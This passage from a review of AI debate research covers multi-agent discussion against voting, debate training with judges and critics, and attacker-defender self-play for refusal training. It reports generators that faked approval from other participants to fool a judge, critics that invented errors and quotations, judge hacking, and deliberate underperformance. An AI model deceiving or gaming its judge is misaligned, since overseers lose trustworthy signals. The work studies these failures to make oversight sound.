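Suppose one argument in 1,000 contains a trick that always fools the judge. In an experiment with 1,000 debates, the trick would appear about once or twice and hardly affect the average accuracy. A training run with a million arguments would contain about 1,000 examples, and rewarding them would make the trick more common. The opponent might learn to expose it fast enough, but experiments with fixed debaters can't measure this because neither side changes as it would during training.

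## Experiments in which models discuss and then agree or vote

Consensus debate has no judge or opposing sides, so researchers measure whether the group's answer is right more often than a single model's. Collecting several independent answers and taking the most common one is simpler and has proved hard to beat.

### The original procedure

The standard procedure comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They ran several copies of a ChatGPT model:

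1. Each copy answers the question independently.
2. Each copy reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes an updated answer.
3. The copies repeat step 2 for a set number of rounds.
4. The group gives the answer that all or most copies have reached.

Groups of three copies of a model, given two rounds of discussion, solved 81.8% of a set of arithmetic problems. A single copy solved 67.0%, and a majority vote without discussion solved 69.0%. On school maths word problems, the groups solved 85%, a single copy 77% and a majority vote 81%. The standard errors on the word problems were nearly 4 points, so the groups' lead over voting there could be due to chance. In some cases every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote can't do.

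The comparison with voting wasn't quite fair. Three copies that answer in two rounds write six answers, while the vote presumably counted three.

### What a vote gains by itself

If three agents judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). When each agent is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, even without discussion.

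Correlated errors shrink this gain. Suppose that with probability c all three agents give the same answer, and otherwise they answer independently. The correlation between any two agents' errors is then c, and the majority is right with probability

0.7c + 0.784(1 − c)

The majority vote's accuracy is 74.2% at c = 0.5 and 70% at c = 1, no better than one agent's. As with juries, voting can even lower accuracy on questions where the agents share a bias.

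Copies of one model are far from independent. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers per question from the small open model Qwen2.5-7B and got only 1.45 different answers on average. Many of those answers were right, but when the model was wrong, it often repeated the same mistake.

### Discussion against voting

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared voting with three kinds of discussion on seven benchmarks, using five agents in each case. The vote used only the agents' first answers, so it took less compute. It also had the highest average score across the benchmarks for both models they tested in full.

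Much of the vote's lead with Qwen came from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the discussion set-up that did best overall was right 76% of the time. On the other six tasks, the two methods tied at about 73% with Qwen, and the vote kept a lead of about 2 points with Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran a larger and better-matched comparison with 23 open models. Three agents discussed for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Discussion beat a single agent by 4 points on average but didn't beat the vote. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because agents had to reread each other's text.

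In *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), five copies of Llama 3.1 8B discussed questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, for three rounds. The control was a vote over 16 samples, which used fewer tokens than the discussion.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Discussion | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, best of nine set-ups | Qwen2.5-7B | seven benchmarks | 73.8% | 76.9% |
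| Choi and colleagues, best of nine set-ups | Llama 3.1 8B | seven benchmarks | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 open models | four benchmarks | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 56.7% | 58.1% |

The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. I think the table shows that discussion at best roughly matches voting, and it uses more compute.

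Most earlier reports of large gains used a weak baseline. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five published discussion methods on nine benchmarks with four models. No method significantly beat a single agent reasoning step by step in more than 20% of the 36 benchmark-model combinations, and voting usually did better still. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer. In 53 of them, the multi-agent system no longer won when the baseline used several samples. Six of the nine studies, including those by Choi and Zhang, were sceptical audits, so these counts don't represent the whole literature.

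Debate can be fairly compared with a vote or with a single agent that uses the extra computation to think for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave debate and a single agent the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and debate 38.0%. Debate was well ahead with 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela consider that too few for any useful reasoning.

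Technical faults can also make discussion look worse than it is. In some runs by Ferreira and colleagues, the transcript filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once), and agents returned empty answers that counted as wrong. Discussion appeared to trail voting by 1.84 points, but rerunning the affected cases with a larger window reduced the gap to 0.06.

### The martingale argument

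Choi and colleagues use a simple model of belief to explain why voting works well. In the model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability proportional to its count. When an agent reads the group's answers, it adds one to an answer's count each time that answer appears.

Suppose three agents each start with a count of 7 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.7. On average, 2.1 of their three answers are right. Each agent then adds all three answers, including its own, to its counts, which gives an average of 9.1 out of 13 for the right answer, or 70% again. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, as here, is called a martingale. A single discussion may raise or lower an agent's belief in the right answer, but expected accuracy doesn't rise, because a right answer is no more persuasive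 than a wrong one.

Such a discussion can eliminate the gain from voting. If the three agents copy one another at random until they all agree, their final answer is right 70% of the time. If they all adopt the initial majority's answer instead, they are right 78.4% of the time, the same as with a vote without discussion.

The theorem depends on agents counting answers and ignoring the reasons given for them. It doesn't apply to agents that can recognise a good reason, because they are pulled towards the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents this theorem alongside one by Hu and colleagues (2025), which shows that discussion can beat the initial majority under different assumptions.

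Real models seem to fall somewhere in between. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, agents changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%, so on balance the changes favored correct answers. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange of answers. But nine independent answers improved accuracy just as much.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for when a round of discussion raises the average agent's accuracy. Let p be that accuracy, a the probability that the round corrects a wrong agent, and b the probability that it misleads a right one. The change in accuracy is

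(1 − p)a − pb

which is positive only if p is below a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% rise to 66%, and agents that start at 90% fall to 84%. This may be why Zhu and colleagues found that discussion tended to help more on harder tasks.

### Giving way to the group

Some groups do worse than the neutral model predicts, because agents with correct answers adopt the wrong answers of others. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. On three benchmarks, they compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion. Discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. In the worst case, the accuracy of a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from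 40% to 28% on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%.

Agents in this study changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, unlike those of Ferreira and colleagues. This may be because the newer models in the later study are better at judging reasons, but the prompts and scoring also differed. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Du and colleagues had already noticed that their models were rather "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback was the cause. Prompts that made the models more stubborn led to longer discussions and better answers.

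Conformity also makes a group's agreement less informative. In the MMLU-Pro experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, all five agents gave the same wrong final answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. A user who trusted unanimous answers would be misled much more often after a discussion.

Models may answer less accurately after debating than after revising their own answers alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% on a hard subset of MMLU when each copy revised its own answer in isolation, and 60.7% when the copies debated.

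Discussion can help most when agents know different things, since a vote can't combine their knowledge. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by giving five agents some shared evidence that favoured a wrong option, while each also held part of the evidence for the right one. Discussion led to the right option 18.2% of the time, compared with 7.7% for a vote among five agents with the same partial evidence. But random guessing would have scored 25%, and a single agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%. All five agents disclosed everything they privately knew in only 6% of cases. When an agent and its four peers all favoured the wrong option, the agent moved away from it only 4.4% of the time. This rose to 63% when messages from unrelated questions replaced the peers' messages. So these agents mostly failed to combine their knowledge, though the experiment used a single small model.

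### Mixed groups, personas and confidence

Errors should be less correlated between different models than between copies of one model. Zhang and colleagues mixed models by drawing each reply at random from GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. With this mix, Du and colleagues' procedure averaged 76.7%, compared with 74.3% and 69.9% for the two models separately.

This shows that mixing models helps, but not that discussion among them does. Ferreira and colleagues compared discussion with voting in 80 mixed teams of three models. Discussion scored 88.4%, while a vote over nine answers from the same three models, the same number of answers that discussion used, scored 89.4%. Discussion scored lower even though mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, against 42.9% for teams of copies of one model.

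Giving copies different personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, made the results worse. Three nearly identical personas lowered scores the most, by 7.3 points on common-sense questions, so the loss didn't come from diversity. Ferreira and colleagues suspect that playing any role takes up capacity that a small model needs for the task.

Choi and colleagues tried to stop agents from abandoning right answers. In one version, an agent whose answer matched the previous round's majority kept it. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's average accuracy from 70.8% to 75.2%, still below the 76.9% for a plain vote. If agents could keep every right answer they produced, the average would be 82.9%, but that requires knowing which answers are right.

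Confidence could serve as a rough substitute. Suppose 70% of answers are right, and agents give right answers an average confidence of 8 out of 10 and wrong ones 6. If answers are weighted by confidence, the right ones carry about 76% of the total weight, which creates the pull towards the truth that the martingale model lacks. Zhu and colleagues prove that weighted updates raise expected accuracy if confidence is correlated with correctness. Because language models are often confidently wrong, the researchers trained the agents to state realistic confidence and to use the confidence other agents stated. They also made the starting answers in each discussion more varied by choosing five from ten samples.

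With both changes, Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 33.5% with a vote. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 29.0% to 35.2%. On MMLU the gains were only 0.5 and 0.2 points. The discussions used many more answers than the five in the vote, so part of the gain may come from extra computation and training.

*HCP-MAD* (2026) combines different models with a weighted vote and reports 54.04% accuracy on GPQA, against 52.53% for a simple majority vote. These percentages correspond to 107 and 104 correct answers out of 198, so the improvement appears to be three questions.

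### What the agents had to gain

In nearly all these experiments, no agent received a reward for being right or for catching another's error. Agreeing carried no penalty, and the agents' tendency to agree came from earlier training. Wynn and colleagues told agents in the prompt that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. The agents gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. A payoff described in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so this experiment doesn't show how training with a real reward would change the agents' behaviour.

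The results therefore neither support nor refute training by adversarial debate, where a critic loses reward for giving in to a wrong answer.

Zhu and colleagues' agents are an exception, because reinforcement learning rewarded them for correct answers and realistic confidence. But the reward depended on an answer key and no agent gained from another's failure, so an agent had a reason to look for errors in its peers' answers only to the extent that this improved its own.

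## Experiments that train debaters by reinforcement learning

Training debaters over thousands of debates with the same judge can show which habits the judge's verdicts reinforce. Researchers have run only a few of these experiments. The two most informative, both from 2026, used mathematics problems with known answers. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts fairly reliable in one experiment, but in the other the critic learned to mislead the judge.

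### Early training on hidden texts

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first clear success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to argue about short stories that the judge couldn't read. One copy defended the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and another defended the most tempting wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts to act as the judge.

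They used a variant of Direct Preference Optimization, a simpler relative of reinforcement learning that works on pairs of texts and makes the better one more likely than the worse one. Each pair consisted of two speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate. If the judge ended up 80% confident in that side after the first speech and 60% after the second, the program trained the model to prefer the first with probability

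1 / (1 + e^(−7 × 0.2)) ≈ 0.80

Here 0.2 is the difference in confidence and 7 is a constant that the researchers chose.

The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, but training a single adviser to persuade the same judge produced no such rise. The debaters also learned to quote the story more, while the adviser learned to quote it less and repeat itself. But rebuttal seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two advisers who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. One-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, worked as well as two-turn ones. So the gain probably came from better quotations, as in many of the experiments with fixed models.

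The researchers assigned the sides, so half of the debaters had to defend a wrong answer. The experiment could therefore measure whether training improved the judge's accuracy, but not whether it improved the accuracy of the model's own answers.

### Training a generator and a critic together

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the trained model's own answers. Their policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, played both generator and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, and the researchers kept half for testing. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so the setup imitates a developer using an older model to supervise a newer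 one.

The generator's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic received the rest. Both players reasoned privately before writing the text that the judge saw. Each run limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess.

The critic exists only to improve the training signal. Kenton and colleagues write in their summary that a developer would keep the generator's first answer and discard the rest. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case as strongly as possible, whether or not the client is guilty. By this standard, it doesn't matter that the critic sometimes lies, as long as the generator learns to give correct answers.

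They compared debate with training on the judge's votes alone, without a critic, and with training on checked answers, which gives a rough upper limit:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| judge alone | 72.6% |
| judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| checked answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered this share of the gap between the judge alone and checked answers:

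(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The 45% is imprecise. The uncertainty intervals published with these accuracies imply that debate's advantage over the judge alone is between about 0.7 and 3.5 points, or 16% to 75% of the gap. That range is too narrow, because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If the answers contained a quarter as much information as independent ones, the range would be twice as wide and include zero. The debate result also combines four runs with different word limits and prompts, while the result for checked answers comes from a single run.

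Kenton and colleagues consider peak accuracy less important than how accuracy changed afterwards. Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, whereas with a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. A developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so a method that stays at its peak accuracy is more useful than one that reaches it only briefly.

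### Measuring whether the judge still works

To detect hacking, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to measure how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. The MCC combines four counts: right answers that the judge approves (TP) or rejects (FN), and wrong answers that it approves (FP) or rejects (TN).

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

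It is 1 when every verdict is correct and around 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Invented numbers show how it behaves with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones:

| State of the judge | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Overall approval | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| working fairly well | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 72% | 0.61 |
| hacked by the generator | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 96% | 0.20 |
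| hacked by the critic | 10 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 10% | 0.22 |

The MCC falls when either player fools the judge. Plain accuracy would greatly understate the damage in the second row, where the judge is still right 72% of the time, compared with 84% in the first. In the experiment, the MCC declined steadily when the generator trained alone and stayed stable for much longer when the generator trained against a critic.

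### What the generator learned without a critic

One published solution shows what hacking looked like. In the problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top letter. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch.

The generator counted 2⁷ = 128 combinations of letters 1 to 7 that might remain and answered 128, treating letter 9 as always coming next. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are therefore k + 2 possibilities instead of one, and adding these up over all 128 combinations gives 704.

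After its mistaken calculation, the generator wrote approving remarks from the other participants. It wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", although no critic took part. It also wrote that a judge found the logic clear, and added "Easy win". The real judge repeated the argument and approved the answer.

By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such impersonation, and by 60% almost all of them did. The generator also learned to use authoritative language, take unjustified shortcuts and declare problems flawed. Over the same period, the judge's visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

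With a critic present, the generator didn't learn to impersonate anyone, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed. In one example, it calculated a minimum from a value that the quantity could never take. The critic pointed this out in under 100 words, and the judge checked the objection and rejected the answer. In another, the generator solved the problem correctly, but the critic invented a contradiction in the generator's reasoning. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

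Part of this difference may come from slower learning. To keep the two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, to a quarter of the single-player value. Only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. A generator learning alone at a quarter of the speed would not have reached the 90% impersonation rate before the run ended.

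But slower learning doesn't easily explain the whole result. Kenton and colleagues tested generators and critics against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The generator made clear progress until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, after which neither improved consistently. So the generator was probably not just at an earlier stage of the same progression as the single player. A single player trained at the lower rate would be the most useful comparison.

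### A weaker judge and an extra reply

In another set of runs, the judge had to decide without private reasoning and in fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. Its verdicts got worse fastest with no critic, more slowly with a critic, and most slowly when the generator could also write a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the generator became nearly as accurate as it did in ordinary debate with the full-strength judge. In preliminary tests, the rebuttal did not help the full-strength judge, probably because a single critique already kept its verdicts stable.

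The critic often bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the generator had misread the question. In the rebuttal, the generator responded with capital letters, bold text and accusations against the critic. But the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw both sides, and the generator's first answers improved. Kenton and colleagues count this tentatively in favour of extra turns.

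### Players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the generator to give wrong answers that looked right. Early in training it followed the instruction, sometimes clumsily, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of a generator given the ordinary prompt, presumably because a right answer was still the easiest way to win the judge's votes.

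This happened with and without a critic, so it is stronger evidence that rewards can override a prompt than it is for debate in particular. Debate again kept the judge's verdicts and the generator's accuracy from getting worse afterwards. The critic's instructions had just as little effect. Under the standard prompt, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved the same way as a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution.

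When the researchers told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, it invented arithmetic errors, and training didn't correct this, but the generator's accuracy still improved. This is a mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is easier to override than a tendency in the weights. Debaters may also be able to resist training by deliberately underperforming. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found early evidence that weaker judges and longer debates slow a model's recovery from this behavior.

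### What failed

Two simpler remedies did worse than the judge alone. In one, the judge chose between two solutions to the same problem, which was meant to make a wrong solution easier to spot beside a correct one. The judge often chose for reasons unrelated to correctness, and hacking was faster. In the other, the generator had to write its solution in short numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more steeply. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the format diverted the model's effort from the mathematics.

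In preliminary tests, debates that allowed draws and debates against a critic that didn't learn were no better than the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train with the generator. Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic did about as well as an optimised one when it selected the best of many answers. The two results may be compatible, because a generator that trains for a long time can learn which errors a fixed critic misses.

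Another experiment suggests that communication between the critic and the weaker judge was a bottleneck. The researchers froze the generator and trained the critic with the answer key. The critic learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for saying whether each solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have tended to stick to its first verdict.

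### When the critic hacks the judge

The main results depend on the word limits. In preliminary runs without them, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. The generator's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though the generator's accuracy held up.

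Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a critic held to this limit may fail to convince the judge of them. The limit also restricts only one way of exploiting the judge. Critics under the limit still used bold text, capitals and claims of catastrophic errors.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) saw more persistent hacking in a similar experiment. They trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder competition problems in the MATH dataset, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In the two-turn version, the critic replied once to the generator's solution. The four-turn version added an answer from the generator and a final statement from the critic. The published results show a single random seed, so they illustrate the hacking more than they measure it.

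The generator's accuracy rose in both versions. It ended between the accuracy of a single player with the same judge and that of a model trained on checked answers. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the four-turn version, its agreement with the truth dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. It often began by agreeing that the solution was correct, which gave the generator nothing to rebut, and attacked the solution only in its final statement.

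The generator probably improved while the judge got worse because the update depends on differences between scores, not on their level. Suppose half of the solutions in a group are right, and the judge at first approves 90% of right ones and 40% of wrong ones. The mean score is 0.65, so a right solution has an average advantage of +0.25. Later, the critic has persuaded the judge to approve only 25% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The mean is now 0.15, and the average advantage of a right solution is +0.10. The signal is weaker but still favours right answers. If the critic wins every debate, the signal disappears, which could partly explain why accuracy collapsed in Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits.

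### Why the two experiments differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | similar to a hard school competition | harder part of MATH |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Last speaker | critic (generator in the three-turn version) | critic |
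| Debate results | four pooled runs | one seed shown |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to task saturation, meaning that Wells and colleagues' policy could already solve nearly all of the problems. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by keeping its reasoning short. Saturation gives a critic more reason to bluff, because if the generator is right 95% of the time, a critic that only points out real errors can win at most about one debate in twenty. But saturation evidently isn't necessary for critic hacking, though it may make it worse. At the 75% accuracy that Kenton and colleagues reached, three solutions in four still have a correct final answer, and their critic also hacked the judge when it could write at length.

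The word limits have the most direct support, because Kenton and colleagues saw the difference with their own models and problems. A critic with 768 tokens can write more than 500 words. But the critics in the other experiment seem to have won by emotive language as much as by length, and a short critique can be emotive too. The limits also can't explain why, without them, the generator's accuracy collapsed in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues but rose in the one by Wells and colleagues. The second run may have been too short for the collapse to happen. Kenton and colleagues published no figures for their unrestricted runs, so the two experiments are hard to compare.

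Wells and colleagues put much of the blame on the critic's last-mover advantage. In their four-turn version, the critic could save its attack for its final statement, which nobody could answer. But the critic also spoke last in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where the judge's verdicts stayed fairly reliable, so speaking last can't be enough on its own to make verdicts unreliable. It may do more harm when the judge is weak. The weakened judge's verdicts held up better when Kenton and colleagues gave the generator the last word, but that version also had one more turn, so the order of speaking may not be the reason. A cleaner test would use the same models and number of turns to compare final statements written at the same time with final statements in which the critic replies.

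Both experiments suggest that a stronger judge is harder to exploit. Kenton and colleagues saw much more bluffing after they weakened their judge. When Wells and colleagues repeated their experiment with a stronger judge, the policy's own starting model, the same hacking appeared more slowly and was less severe. But debate may also help less when the judge is stronger. The Wells judge was already nearly perfect at recognising right answers when training began, and debate gave no clear advantage over a single player. This fits what Elasky and colleagues found, that an untrained critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

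The best-supported explanation is therefore the combination of short critiques and a judge that can check them. Neither removes the incentive to bluff, because in both experiments the critic gains from every rejection, even of a correct answer. One proposal is to penalise the critic heavily when the generator can show that a critique is spurious. Another is to have something other than the judge check the critique. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names a specific requirement that the generator's text probably violates, and an external validator decides whether it does. A bluff then earns no reward unless the validator is also wrong, but the method requires critiques that a validator can reliably check. Carro and colleagues, who cite both experiments, consider debate training promising but regard preventing judge exploitation as an open problem.

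### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models for prover-estimator debate, in which one player splits a claim into subclaims and the other assigns each one a probability. They used a separate copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for each role, and the questions were about long stories. Larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the final subclaims by majority vote.

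The estimator trained in every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to the checked answers. The prover trained only in every fifth iteration, in line with the theory. Its training used GRPO with a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story.

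Guan and Hou describe these outcomes as degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator or convey no information. They attribute them to a structural mismatch between what the theory rewards and what gradient-based training can learn, not to the small scale of the experiment. Their own measurements make this hard to accept. The KL divergence, which measures how far the prover had moved from its starting point, stayed almost flat, and they note that a frozen prover would probably have behaved in much the same way. A model that has hardly changed can't have learned to exploit the estimator, so the failures more likely came from a small model doing a task it was never good at.

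The prover also received very little training, with an update every fifth iteration for at most 100 iterations, or no more than 20 updates. Guan and Hou tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, which did not improve either. But the larger one took four days to complete 120 iterations, which would be 24 prover updates on the same schedule. The limitations they list include model size, computing power, shallow debates and noisy checking, any of which could explain the failure instead of a structural cause.

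A mismatch like the one Guan and Hou describe could still exist. The theory predicts very weak training signals for deep or unstable arguments, and an equilibrium that favours honesty is of little use if training can't reach it. To test this, researchers would need a prover that produces coherent subclaims and an estimator that beats guessing before training the two together. Guan and Hou propose a similar sequence for future work. If learning still failed, even with larger models, the structural explanation would be much stronger.

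### From mathematics to tasks without an answer key

Researchers can check the answers to mathematics problems, so they can detect failures that the reward conceals. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports an extreme example from self-play without a critic. On a set of school mathematics problems, training raised the judge's approval of a model's answers from 72% to 94%, while their accuracy stayed at 20%.

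If a critic can persuade a judge that a correct calculation is wrong, it can probably do the same with a research proposal, where the judge has less to check it against. The hacks may also generalize easily. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at solving them. They suggest this is because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while a mathematical skill applies only to some.

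Success in mathematics is weaker evidence that the training would work on other tasks. A judge can check the algebra and reject a bluff, as in the example above, but no calculation can settle whether a summary omits something important or whether a line of research is worth pursuing. On those questions, a confident but empty objection may be much harder to dismiss. Disputes about values may not have a right answer for the critic to defend.

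The mathematics task may, however, have been unusually hard for debate, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. A flawed solution can still end in the right answer, so even after the critic found a flaw, the judge might have needed to solve the problem itself. When a developer wants to reward sound reasoning, finding the flaw may be enough.

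The answer key didn't enter the rewards in the debate runs, but the researchers could use it to find out which designs worked. They could see, for example, that short critiques prevented a collapse in accuracy and that numbered steps made things worse. A developer training on open-ended research would have to borrow such settings from mathematics, without an answer key to check whether they still worked. The developer could still see some warning signs, such as a critic that wins nearly every debate, critiques that keep getting longer, or text in capitals and invented quotations in the transcripts. A generator that produces subtly wrong but persuasive work might show none of these signs.

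Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger judge, which takes no part in training, as a substitute for known answers. A developer would train a smaller policy with a smaller judge and periodically check whether the stronger judge agreed that the work was improving. This would reveal tricks that fool only the smaller judge, but not mistakes that both judges share. Researchers could use mathematics problems to help measure that risk in advance, by comparing the stronger judge's opinion with the answer key at every stage of training and seeing how often the judge misses a decline.

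## Experiments that train an attacker and a defender together

Adversarial training can also teach a model to refuse dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones. An attacker writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, a defender replies, and a judge's verdict determines the rewards for both.

Developers more often search for prompts that defeat a fixed model, retrain the model to resist those prompts, and then search again. An attacker that trains against a fixed model gains little by looking for new attacks once it finds one that works. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained an attacker against a fixed model, and 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. When the defender trained too, no tactic exceeded 30% of attacks, because an attack stops earning reward once the defender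 has learned to resist it.

OpenAI reports that it built an attacker called GPT-Red through such self-play and used it to train GPT-5.6, according to *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026).

### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues use one set of weights for both roles, with different instructions for each. The attacker receives a plain request, which is harmful half the time. It rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt. A classifier called WildGuard then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

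The defender's reward has one part for harmlessness and another for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth one point, the main outcomes are:

| Prompt | Defender's answer | Harmlessness | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| harmful | harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| harmless | helpful answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| harmless | refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

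The attacker's reward is the opposite of the defender's, plus a bonus for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Both players also get a small reward for following the required format.

These rewards discourage the defender from refusing every prompt but still favour caution. Suppose the defender thinks a prompt is harmful with probability q, and that answering a harmful prompt would do harm. Refusing earns 2q on average, and answering earns 2(1 − q) − 2q = 2 − 4q. The defender therefore earns more on average by refusing whenever q is above 1/3, even if the prompt is probably harmless.

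### What the equilibrium guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium of a simplified game, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. In this game, an unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and any other safe answer scores 0 or more. If some prompt got an unsafe answer at equilibrium, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would score −1. But the defender could then score 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its strategy, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

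"Safe" here means whatever the reward model scores as safe. The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and learners in zero-sum games can cycle through strategies instead.

The extra rewards for format and faithful rewriting also make the theorem harder to apply, because they aren't zero-sum. Liu and colleagues reinterpret them as limits on what each player may do, and say that the theorem then applies unchanged. But one of these limits is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, and the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything. The proof would instead need a permitted defender that reliably refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, which is the kind of defender the training is meant to produce.

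### Changes in safety and usefulness

The table shows results before and after Self-RedTeam training. The first two measures use disguised prompts from the WildJailbreak collection. The third is how often a judge model rates the model's answers above GPT-4o's on ordinary requests.

| Model | Harmful answers to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts answered | Win rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
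| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 21.1% → 21.2% |
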